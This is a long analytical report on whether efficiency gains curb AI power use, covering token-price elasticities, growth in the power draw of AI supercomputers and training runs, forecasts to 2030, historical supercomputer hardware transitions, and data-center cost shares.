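*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "reinvestment test" for companies that present efficiency as an environmental benefit. A company has to show what it did with the savings, because lower energy use per task proves little if the savings went to running more tasks. The paper examines the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and the data-center operator Equinix, and finds that all five describe efficiency alongside continued expansion and none promises to limit its total computing. It doesn't measure rebound, though, and anyone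 who claims that efficiency caused the expansion also has to show where the savings went.

Larger training runs are only one of the uses companies have stated for efficiency gains. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and told investors that this would make the model profitable once its revenue has grown. OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, which passes savings on to customers. These gains are in running models, so they save money on every request. A developer could still spend the resulting profits on its next training run, but its accounts would not show that the money came from efficiency gains.

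### What customers do when tokens get cheaper

Token prices offer better evidence of cause and effect, because they sometimes change for reasons that have little to do with demand. If total revenue grows when token prices fall, the next model is worth more, and developers can justify a larger training run.

Demirer and colleagues provide the most careful estimate of how token use responds to price. Several companies host the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices, so they could compare sales of an identical product on the same day. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated that a 1% lower price goes with 1.11% more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with an elasticity from about 0.7 to 1.5.

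Even 1.11 is too high an elasticity for the whole market. When one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, so total use may hardly change. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the market-wide elasticity is well below their estimate and that their results are evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. They don't rule out a long-run effect, since a business may need a year or more to build AI into its work. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi ran a separate regression and also found an elasticity of "almost exactly one", with price explaining only 18% of the variation in token volumes within a model.

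OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* examines much larger price cuts, which OpenAI made on two new models from 27 July to 14 August 2026. For most of that period, Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 11% for Sol, a third model launched on the same day and sold at full price. These figures imply price elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, and higher total spending on both.

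OpenRouter has an interest in this conclusion because it earns a fee on each sale, but its own data show why the result doesn't extend to the whole market. Terra and Luna's share of the platform's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. Use of competing models still rose slightly, so some of the extra tokens may have been new demand.

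When the sale ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet customers used 38% more of the two models' tokens over the next six days than during the sale. An elasticity calculated from those two periods would wrongly suggest that higher prices increase demand. The models were only weeks old and their use was spreading quickly, and such growth in a new market can easily outweigh the effect of price.

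Over longer periods, customers seem to have used much of the gain to buy better models, which is the performance effect on the buyer's side. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly constant. The effect has limits, because even in December 2025 most tokens came from models well below the best available. Programmers bought models close to the frontier, while translation customers mostly chose cheap ones.

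Demand for the best models shows some signs of saturation in ordinary uses. In September 2026 the chief economist of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told Fortune (2026) that customers were beginning to treat tokens as a commodity. Cheaper tokens had not sharply increased demand for the best models. If that pattern spreads, developers will earn less from each frontier improvement, and the value of larger training runs will level off.

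In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper tokens lead businesses to redesign their software around agents, which reason for longer, keep more text in memory and use other tools. Each task then uses many more tokens, and demand for compute rises enough to more than offset the efficiency gain. Zhang and Zhang report that a simulation of the AI industry confirms this, but they also state that it adds no mechanism beyond those in their equations, so it shows only what their assumptions imply. Testing whether businesses respond this way would require data on tokens per task before and after a price cut.

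None of these estimates measures how a frontier developer's training budget responds to the cost of compute. Hundreds of thousands of customers buy tokens and can change how much they buy from day to day, whereas a handful of developers commit to training clusters years ahead, based on what they expect the next model to earn. If the price elasticity of demand for tokens is near 1, a price cut would leave revenue about the same, so the case for a larger training run would have to come from new uses that only a better model can serve.

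## How has the power draw of frontier training grown while chips became more efficient?

Developers have increased the speed of their largest AI systems much faster than chip makers have improved energy efficiency. As a result, the power capacity of the leading systems has roughly doubled every year since 2019. These trends show how much faster efficiency would have had to improve to keep power from rising, but not what developers would have built without the efficiency gains.

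### Leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this growth. It covers 500 AI supercomputers that opened between January 2019 and early 2025, using data from company announcements, the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, and Epoch AI's records of notable models. Each system had to occupy a single campus, use chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

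The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they opened. Each system's power requirement is the published figure where one exists. Otherwise, it is an estimate based on the number and type of chips, with power added for the rest of the computing equipment, cooling and power conversion.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
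|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Peak speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Power requirement | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |

Chip speed grew faster than speed per watt, so power per chip rose by about 20% a year on these figures. Total power rose both for this reason and because developers installed more chips. Total computing speed grew 2.5-fold each year, so energy efficiency would have had to improve at the same rate to keep power constant. It improved by about a third each year, almost entirely because of better chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year. Hardware cost rose nearly as fast as power, as one would expect if the cost of AI chips per watt stays roughly constant.

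The leading company-owned systems became 2.7 times faster each year, compared with 1.9 times for systems owned by governments and universities. If efficiency improved by 34% a year in both groups, the power draw of the leading systems doubled annually at companies and rose by about 40% a year in the public sector. Pilz and colleagues attribute the rapid growth mainly to commercial investment in AI, which public research budgets did not match.

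The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and Google publishes little about its own chips. The confidence intervals don't account for missing systems, and adding a few large ones could change the growth rates. The growth rates also depend on the starting date, because several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend.

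### From Summit to Colossus

Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the highest power requirement of any system at the start of the study in January 2019. By the end of the study in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had the highest.

| | Summit | Colossus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7× |
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57× |
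| Power requirement | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.5× |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× |

Summit's speed in the table is its number of chips multiplied by 125 trillion FLOP/s, NVIDIA's rating for the V100. A footnote in the paper gives a figure ten times higher, which is almost certainly a misprint because the paper also puts Colossus at over 50 times Summit's performance.

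Over the six years from Summit to Colossus, the power needed for a fixed speed fell by about 60%, while the power requirement of the leading system rose 23-fold. Colossus would have needed about 740 MW at Summit's efficiency. Matching Summit's speed at Colossus's efficiency would take only about 5 MW and some 3,500 H100s.

The two machines suggest a much slower improvement in efficiency than the full dataset does. A 2.5-fold gain over about six years is only 16% a year, whereas 34% a year would have produced a sixfold gain. Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, but power use outside the chips may explain part of the difference. Summit needed about 470 watts per AI chip and Colossus about 1,500, while the chips' own power ratings rose less, from 300 to 700 watts. Some of the chips' 3.4-fold efficiency gain was therefore lost at the level of the whole facility.

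Some of the difference may also be measurement error, since the figure for Colossus is an estimate, and Epoch AI also gives a slightly lower one of 280 MW. Even a sixfold efficiency gain would have offset only a small part of a 57-fold increase in speed.

### The largest sites since 2024

More recent data come from Epoch AI, which tracks individual data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. That capacity rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The trend is based on only about ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation with random errors added to the data, most results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

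The record for power draw has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, which implies that capacity per watt improved about 1.4-fold a year, the same rate that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware in general.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI usually estimates a site's computing capacity from its power capacity and the efficiency of the chips its owner is likely to use. The implied improvement therefore partly reflects assumptions about those chips. The 2.3-fold growth also does not show that power is now rising faster than in the earlier study, which measured the total power needs of systems in the top ten. The newer series covers only the computing equipment at the single largest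 site, over a much shorter period.

By late 2026, the computing equipment at the largest sites needed about one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle campus first in November, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Epoch AI's other estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW, about 1.3 times the first, which would make it the largest. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the approximate size of the two sites is clear but their order is uncertain.

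Several companies are building larger sites. Epoch AI projects the following capacities for computing equipment:

| Site | Projected capacity | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

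Under Epoch AI's default assumption for cooling and other overheads at Microsoft and similar companies, Fairwater Wisconsin would draw about 2.7 GW in total. If the largest system's power doubled every year from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025, it would reach about 2.8 GW when Fairwater is due to open. Current construction plans would therefore roughly continue the earlier trend.

Plans of this size often slip. An older list from Epoch AI had Colossus 2 reaching about 1,560 MW in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects that capacity in 2027. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, forecasts that only half of the data centers above 100 MW proposed across the industry will be built, and that only half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only a quarter of the planned power will be in active use. That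 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out any power used at sites that open below their planned size. The sites on Epoch AI's list should also do better than the average proposal, because they are all already under construction.

The computing capacity of the largest site may also fall behind its recent trend. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 and calls this a return to trend, but extending Epoch AI's growth rate from August 2024 gives about 5.3 million.

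### How much of a site does one training run use?

A site's power capacity is only an upper limit on the draw of any training run it hosts, because its chips also serve customers and run experiments. Average consumption is also typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed. This probably overstates the unused capacity, because they counted each chip's speed in its fastest number format and many developers trained in a slower one. But the speed of the largest supercomputers and the speed needed for the largest runs grew at similar rates, so the growth of the supercomputers has been a reasonable guide to the growth of the runs.

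It is less clear whether this still holds. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database to track the highest power draw of any known training run. In August 2026 the record was still a little over 100 MW, about a tenth of the capacity of the largest sites. The tracker is a personal project and can include only runs with enough public information, so it may have missed a larger one.

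### Compute growth divided by efficiency and duration

A joint white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, explains why power has grown so much more slowly than training compute. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses the identity from the start of this account, but with growth rates instead of amounts. If PUE and utilization stay constant:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

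Training compute for frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, the efficiency of leading chips about 1.4-fold, and the duration of training runs about 1.26-fold. Dividing 4 by 1.4 and 1.26 implies that power draw has grown 2.27-fold a year. Direct estimates from the hardware used for frontier models give 2.1-fold to 2.2-fold, so the three factors account for the historical trend fairly well.

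Longer training runs account for a substantial part of the power savings. Without them, power draw would have grown about 2.9-fold a year. With longer runs but no efficiency gains, it would have grown about 3.2-fold a year, so efficiency would have had to improve by that same factor each year to keep power draw constant.

GPT-4 and Grok 3 show the same pattern. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4. EPRI puts the capacity of its cluster at about 150 MW, roughly seven times the 22 MW for GPT-4. More efficient chips, a longer run and any improvement in utilization account for the remaining factor of about three.

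Training for longer does not reduce the total energy a run uses, however. If a developer trains the same model on half as many chips for twice as long, the power draw halves but the energy used stays about the same. At the historical rates, the energy used for the largest run would grow by a factor of 4/1.4, or almost threefold, each year.

### Energy and materials per training run

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) examined energy use directly, and whether more efficient hardware, better algorithms and cleaner electricity had reduced the environmental impact of training AI models. It covered 234 of the 897 models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems, a little over half of them language or speech models.

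The estimates start from the total hours the graphics cards ran. For 131 models, this is the number of cards multiplied by the reported duration of the run. For the other 103, it is training compute divided by the card's peak speed, assuming 27% utilization. Multiplying these hours by the cards' rated power gives an estimate of their electricity use. The estimates then add electricity for the rest of the server and the cooling, and include the impact of manufacturing the equipment.

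For GPT-4, this method gives 57 million GPU-hours and 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over a run of about 95 days, that averages about 14 MW, which is plausible for a cluster with the 22 MW capacity that EPRI reports. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, over nine times as much electricity for about 25 times the compute. The two estimates use different methods, but they are consistent with the general pattern that energy use has risen even though energy per operation has fallen a lot.

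Morand and colleagues found that energy use per training run rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025, as did carbon emissions and the use of scarce metals. Emissions from training new models increased even in a simulation where the carbon emitted per unit of electricity fell by 25% every year from 2019. Hardware manufacturing accounted for an average of 23% of emissions and nearly all of the metal use. Replacing chips early can therefore save electricity while adding to the material footprint.

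They also found that models trained on more efficient cards tended to use more energy, which they describe as consistent with a rebound effect. But the correlation, like the spending record, is equally consistent with budgets that grew for other reasons.

Their evidence on software is less convincing. They measure software efficiency by training compute per parameter, which they expected better methods to reduce. Training is usually estimated to take six FLOP per parameter for each token, so this ratio mostly measures how much text the developer used. A developer who trains a smaller model on far more text may get better performance for the same total compute, yet the model would score as less efficient. So although they found that the ratio stayed stable or rose, software gains may still have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance.

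The rise in energy use doesn't depend on that measure. The study probably understates the total because it counts only the final training run, and experiments and smaller trial models can account for at least half of the footprint of developing a model.

### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will need between 4 and 16 GW. Their calculation starts from about 100 MW in early 2025 and uses the following assumptions:

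| Factor | Historical growth per year | Growth assumed to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.40× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Duration | 1.26–1.5× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Resulting power | about 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× |

The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly double operations per joule. Developers can make that switch only once, so it raises efficiency growth for only a few years. The forecast's central case still has power growing faster than before, at about 2.6-fold a year, mainly because training runs are expected to lengthen more slowly, so each increase in training compute needs more power.

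The forecast range is wide because growth compounds. Power growing 2.9-fold a year would be four times as high after five years as power growing 2.2-fold. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 GW and have two million chips, with a hardware cost of $200 billion. Their estimate falls within the range but does not independently support it, because Epoch AI contributed to both studies and both extrapolate from recent growth.

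Epoch AI has published new measurements of data centers since the forecast appeared in August 2025, but its collection of work on AI energy use includes no revised forecast. The newer evidence is mixed. At the forecast growth rates, the largest training run would have needed roughly 330–490 MW by August 2026, about three to five times the publicly known record of a little over 100 MW. But the largest sites could already host a run of that size, and the sites planned for 2028 are large enough for the 1–2 GW runs forecast for that year. The forecast does not cover whether companies can supply 10 GW to a single run by 2030.

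The forecast also assumes no rebound. It treats growth in training compute as independent of growth in efficiency, so every efficiency gain reduces projected power. EPRI and Epoch AI acknowledge that a breakthrough in energy efficiency could instead speed up compute growth, especially if power supply limits the size of runs. They therefore also extrapolate the past growth in power without breaking it down into its causes.

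The choice matters little if efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate, but it would matter a lot if efficiency improved much faster. Suppose efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, and training duration kept growing at its historical rate. If training compute still grew fourfold a year, power would rise by only about 13% a year. If developers instead kept expanding power at the old rate, training compute would grow eightfold a year. It is hard to tell from past data which is more likely, because efficiency has improved at a fairly steady 25–40% a year for as long as frontier training has existed. The outcome might fall between the two, because larger runs also need more training data and preliminary experiments, and developers may not be able to prepare these fast enough for eightfold growth in compute, even with better chips.

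## Did leading supercomputers shrink when their underlying hardware changed?

Frontier AI training has so far relied on steadily improving GPUs and similar chips, with no abrupt change of hardware, but the longer history of computing includes three such changes. Builders replaced vacuum tubes with transistors around 1960, separate transistors with integrated circuits over the next fifteen years, and custom-built processors with thousands of mass-produced microprocessors in the 1990s. Leading machines sometimes shrank during these changes, though none of the declines in power use was permanent. This history therefore gives only partial support to the idea that AI data centers will stay large whatever replaces the GPU.

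### Eleven leading machines

All eleven machines in the table were among the largest or fastest of their time. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

| Machine | Year | Speed per second | Power | Floor area | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | 5,000 additions | 150 kW | 170 m² | $8 million |
| SAGE AN/FSQ-7 | 1958 | 75,000 instructions | up to 3 MW | 2,000 m² | – |
| IBM Stretch | 1961 | 714,000 additions | 100 kW | 190 m² | $84 million |
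| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 3 × 10⁶ FLOP | 30 kW | 18 m² | $25 million |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP | 115 kW | 5 m² | $42 million |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP | 850 kW | 150 m² | about $90 million |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3.2 MW | 3,250 m² | about $650 million |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2.35 MW | 560 m² | about $150 million |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 17.8 MW | 720 m² | about $540 million |
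| Frontier | 2022 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 21 MW | 680 m² | about $660 million |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 30 MW | 700 m² | about $615 million |

The speeds listed for the CDC 6600 and the Cray-1 are theoretical peaks. From ASCI Red onwards, the speeds are results from the 64-bit test that the Top500 list uses, so they are not comparable with the 16-bit speeds of AI supercomputers.

The power figures usually cover the computer alone, but the 24 MW that Pilz and colleagues give for Tianhe-2 includes cooling. ENIAC's figure was 150 kW when the US War Department announced it and 174 kW in Weik (1955), *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, by which time engineers had modified the machine. The floor areas are even rougher, because the Cray-1's covers only its cabinets and the Earth Simulator's covers the whole building. The table gives no price for the FSQ-7, which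 the US Air Force bought as part of a much larger air-defense program.

These problems are small compared with the changes over time. From the Cray-1 to El Capitan, speed increased by a factor of about 11 billion. Electrical power increased by a factor of about 260, or 12% a year. The electrical power of leading AI supercomputers has recently doubled every year.

The early machines were also much smaller than today's supercomputers. Apart from the FSQ-7, every machine in the table up to 1976 drew between 30 and 150 kW. For thirty years, the world's fastest scientific computers were large for their time but used no more power than one or two of today's 72-GPU racks.

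### Vacuum tubes to transistors

A vacuum tube switches current inside a heated glass bulb, while a transistor does so in a small piece of solid material. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time* (Koomey, Berard et al., 2009) estimates that a logic gate made from separate transistors used about a tenth of the power of one made from tubes. A 1950s survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories reported a trend towards transistors and "reduced space, weight and power".

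Whether the leading machine shrank when transistors replaced vacuum tubes depends on which tube computer counts as the leader. The largest was the FSQ-7, which combined radar data for SAGE, the American air-defense system, and filled a floor of a building. Stretch, IBM's first transistorized supercomputer, was faster than the FSQ-7 and drew about 97% less power. But the FSQ-7 was large partly because it had to run around the clock with a second computer on standby.

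A fairer comparison is with the IBM 704, a tube machine also built for scientific work. Stretch, which used transistors, drew 100 kW, a third more than the 704's 75 kW, and was about 76 times as fast on the scale that Koomey and colleagues use. IBM had promised 100 times, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Stretches its Capabilities*, and Stretch became known as a failure for missing the target.

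The CDC 6600, which used separate transistors as Stretch did, was about three times as fast. It had less than a third of Stretch's power consumption, a tenth of its floor space and 30% of its price. This is the clearest case in the table of a leading machine shrinking in every respect. It came three years after the change of hardware, once designers had learned to use transistors well. By 1976 the Cray-1 drew more power than Stretch had, so the decline lasted at most about fifteen years. No machine in the table exceeded the FSQ-7's 3 MW until the Earth Simulator in 2002.

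### Separate transistors to integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip. The Cray-1, which used such chips throughout, had about 50 times the peak speed of the CDC 6600 and did about 14 times as many operations per joule. It therefore used almost four times as much power.

Floor area, however, fell from about 18 to 5 square meters with the Cray-1. Cray packed its circuits into a C-shaped cabinet less than three meters across to shorten the wires, which reduced the time signals took to travel. The heat produced per square meter rose more than tenfold. Heat density kept rising in later machines such as the four-processor Cray X-MP, the fastest computer of 1983 to 1985, which drew 345 kW in a cabinet of about the same size. Supercomputers were using more electricity in less space, so an inspector looking for large buildings would have missed their growth.

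### Custom vector processors to microprocessors

Cray's machines had a few very fast vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. During the 1990s, laboratories began to connect thousands of microprocessors instead. These were slower but cheap, because manufacturers mass-produced them for ordinary computers. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, had over 9,000 Intel processors of a type sold for desktop and office machines. It drew about two and a half times as much power as the Cray X-MP and took up roughly 30 times as much floor space.

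The new design made larger machines possible as well as cheaper ones. The need for short wires had limited the size of a Cray. A machine like ASCI Red could grow by adding cabinets, as long as programmers could divide the work among them. AI clusters can also grow this way, and a new kind of hardware that couldn't would limit their size regardless of demand.

Vector processors led once more from 2002 to 2004, when the fastest computer was Japan's Earth Simulator, which used 5,120 of them to model the climate. In 2008, Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos built from microprocessors, was 29 times as fast as the Earth Simulator. It used about a quarter less power and a sixth of the floor space, and it cost less than a quarter as much. Five years later, Tianhe-2 in China used more than seven times as much power as Roadrunner.

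The leading machine's power use fell again when laboratories adopted GPUs on a large scale. Summit, the 2018 leader, needed 13 MW, just over half of Tianhe-2's 24 MW. Power use then rose again with Frontier and El Capitan. From Tianhe-2 to El Capitan, energy efficiency improved about 31-fold but speed rose 51-fold, so power use rose by two thirds. The price rose only about 14% after inflation. Laboratories with almost constant budgets used all of the efficiency gain to increase speed.

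### Why power rose faster than budgets

The price column explains much of this history. Dividing price by power gives the cost of one watt of computer, which has changed enormously:

| Machine | Price per watt, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|
| ENIAC | $53 |
| IBM Stretch | $840 |
| Cray-1 | $365 |
| ASCI Red | about $110 |
| Roadrunner | about $65 |
| El Capitan | about $21 |

Stretch cost ten times as much as ENIAC but drew a third less power, because its transistors were expensive but used little electricity. After the Cray-1, the cost per watt fell about 18-fold, while the price of the leading machine rose about 15-fold. Together, these changes account for the 260-fold rise in power. Measured in doublings, larger budgets explain only about half of that growth, and the lower cost per watt explains the rest.

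The cost per watt of AI chips has stayed almost flat. If it remains flat, the power draw of future AI sites will follow spending much more closely than that of supercomputers did between 1976 and 2024.

### The same speed in a smaller machine

A list of record holders doesn't show how much power later computers needed to match older speeds. Koomey and colleagues collected the measured power and full-load speed of 76 computers from 1946 to 2009, taking most of the speeds from Nordhaus. They divided speed by power to get computations per kilowatt-hour, which doubled every 1.57 years. This trend is now known as Koomey's law.

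The overall trend is very regular, but the data for individual periods are thin. In the tube era, from 1946 to 1958, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. During the change to transistors, from 1958 to 1963, the estimated doubling time was 1.18 years, but machines of the same date differed in efficiency by up to a factor of a hundred, and time explains only a fifth of the variation. The estimate for 1963 to 1981 is based on five computers.

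Their data also make it possible to find a small machine that matched each former leader:

| Former leader | Power | Small machine at least as fast | Power | Leader at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1946) | 150 kW | CDC 160 (1960) | 700 W | Stretch, 100 kW |
| Stretch (1961) | 100 kW | Apple Macintosh (1984) | 33 W | Cray X-MP, 345 kW |
| Cray-1 (1976) | 115 kW | Dell OptiPlex (1999) | 86 W | ASCI Red, 850 kW |

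Within 14 to 23 years, a machine the size of a desk or smaller could match the speed of what had been a national laboratory's best computer, while the leading machines of the day still drew 100 kW or more. The match is approximate because a single speed figure leaves out differences in memory and in the kind of arithmetic each machine did well, but this hardly affects the conclusion. A 2008 MacBook drew 28 watts and was about 155 times as fast as the Cray-1. At the laptop's efficiency, matching the Cray-1's speed would take about 0.18 watts, and matching ENIAC's would take about 38 billionths of a watt.

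Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, describe the same two possibilities for battery-powered devices. Every year and a half, a device could either do a fixed task with half the power or do twice as much with the same power. They expected sensors to use less power and laptops to do more computing.

Desktop computers mostly went the second way too. The IBM PC of 1981 drew 72 watts and a Dell OptiPlex of 2009 drew 74, although the Dell was over 70,000 times as fast. Buyers had settled on roughly how much cost, heat and noise they would accept, and manufacturers put the efficiency gains into speed. The number of machines also grew, from about 2 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008.

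Small machines should take longer to match a supercomputer's speed in future. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* reports that after about 2000, as it became harder to shrink transistors without wasting power, peak efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years. That is roughly a 16-fold gain in a decade, compared with about 100-fold before. Power fell about 1,300-fold from the Cray-1 to the OptiPlex, a drop that would take some 27 years at the slower rate.

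### How far the analogy holds

A list of the world's fastest computers selects for size. The fastest machine in any year is likely to combine good hardware with an unusually large budget, so it will be larger than most other machines, whatever hardware they use. The list would still consist of large machines even if nearly everyone else had used efficiency gains to save money. The absolute figures are more useful because selection did not prevent them from falling, and they sometimes fell.

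Large computers also used to deliver more speed per dollar. In 1953 Herb Grosch proposed that a computer's speed rises with the square of its price, and a study of machines from 1951 to 1963 found that this roughly held. Two computers that each sold for half the price of a large one would together have had only half its speed. Cheap microprocessors ended that advantage. Leading machines grew anyway, which suggests that laboratories wanted speed in a single system, not just the cheapest computation.

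The difference in buyers is more serious. Governments paid for most of these machines, often for weapons work. Los Alamos, for example, used the first Stretch to design nuclear weapons. Pilz and colleagues note that government projects shaped the Top500 list and that their budgets grew slowly. They cite a growth rate of 1.45-fold a year for the speed of the list's top machine between 1994 and 2023. This looks too low. At that rate, El Capitan would be about 23,000 times as fast as ASCI Red, but it is about 1.6 million times as fast, which implies growth of 1.7-fold a year. Leading AI supercomputers have still grown much faster, at 2.5-fold a year.

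An AI company's budget can rise faster than a weapons laboratory's, because investors will add money if they expect the next model to earn more. It can also fall faster, because a laboratory with a fixed mission keeps buying supercomputers through a recession. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about how a collapse in demand would affect leading machines.

Halving the spacing between points in a three-dimensional weather model gives eight times as many points and usually requires twice as many time steps, so it usually takes 16 times the computation. Forecasters could therefore always use a faster machine, just as AI developers can use a larger training run. But a finer simulation mainly helps the laboratory that ran it, whereas a company can sell access to one trained model to millions of customers. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason to spend on the largest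 run, as long as customers will pay for better models.

### What it implies for a change away from GPUs

Three transitions are a small sample, and other things changed at the same time, including military budgets and the market for personal computers. Still, the transitions are evidence against the idea that a new kind of hardware would by itself make leading machines permanently small. How long the leading machine's power use stayed down depends on the starting point. It passed Stretch's level again within about fifteen years, but no machine in the table passed the FSQ-7's level until 44 years later.

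A temporary decline could still matter. If the power use of the largest AI sites fell by 70%, as supercomputer power use did from Stretch to the CDC 6600, and took a decade to recover, rules based on megawatts would miss many frontier runs in the meantime. The supercomputer record does not rule this out.

The record of leading supercomputers is least informative about sudden, very large efficiency gains. The move from tubes to transistors made each logic gate about ten times more efficient, equal to about five years of progress at Koomey's rate. A thousandfold gain took about 16 years at that rate, which gave laboratories time to write new programs, find money and put up buildings. Proponents of photonic and other new hardware sometimes hope for gains that large within one or two chip generations. No leading machine in the table had such a sudden gain, so the record can't show how quickly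 developers would find a use for the extra computation.

Physics probably leaves room for such gains. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers that use electrons for switching could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient. By 2009 their efficiency had improved about 40,000-fold, according to Koomey and colleagues, which left room for a further improvement of about 2.5 million-fold.

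The size of the first sites built with new hardware would depend heavily on the hardware's price. Stretch cost ten times as much as ENIAC but drew less power, because its components were expensive and used little electricity. Microprocessors were cheap relative to the power they used, and laboratories filled halls with them.

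## Which efficiency gains make a facility smaller: cheaper chips or lower energy use?

On a fixed budget, a developer can run fewer megawatts when each watt of data center costs more per year to equip, house and power. Hardware that uses less energy at the same price raises that cost, because each watt then supplies more chips, so the site shrinks. If hardware gets cheaper but uses as much energy as before, the cost per watt falls and the site grows. The strength of each effect depends on how the developer's costs divide between chips and power.

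### What developers pay for

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost, including experiments and research staff, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For a larger group of frontier models released by the end of 2023, they broke down the hardware and energy costs of the final training run. Epoch AI produced a newer breakdown in May 2026, modeling the yearly cost of a typical US data center with 1 GW of computing equipment.

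| Estimate | Computing hardware | Energy | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, full development of four models | 47–64% | 2–6% | Research staff, 29–49% |
| Cottier and colleagues, final runs | AI chips 44%, rest of the server 29%, cluster network 17% | 9% | Not counted |
| Epoch AI, 1 GW data center | Servers 60% | About 7% | About 33%, including networking, buildings and taxes |

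For hardware, Cottier and colleagues count only the value lost during each training run, at a rate of about 28% a year. They therefore estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Their estimates exclude the data center building, so energy's share of the full cost of those runs was somewhat below 9%.

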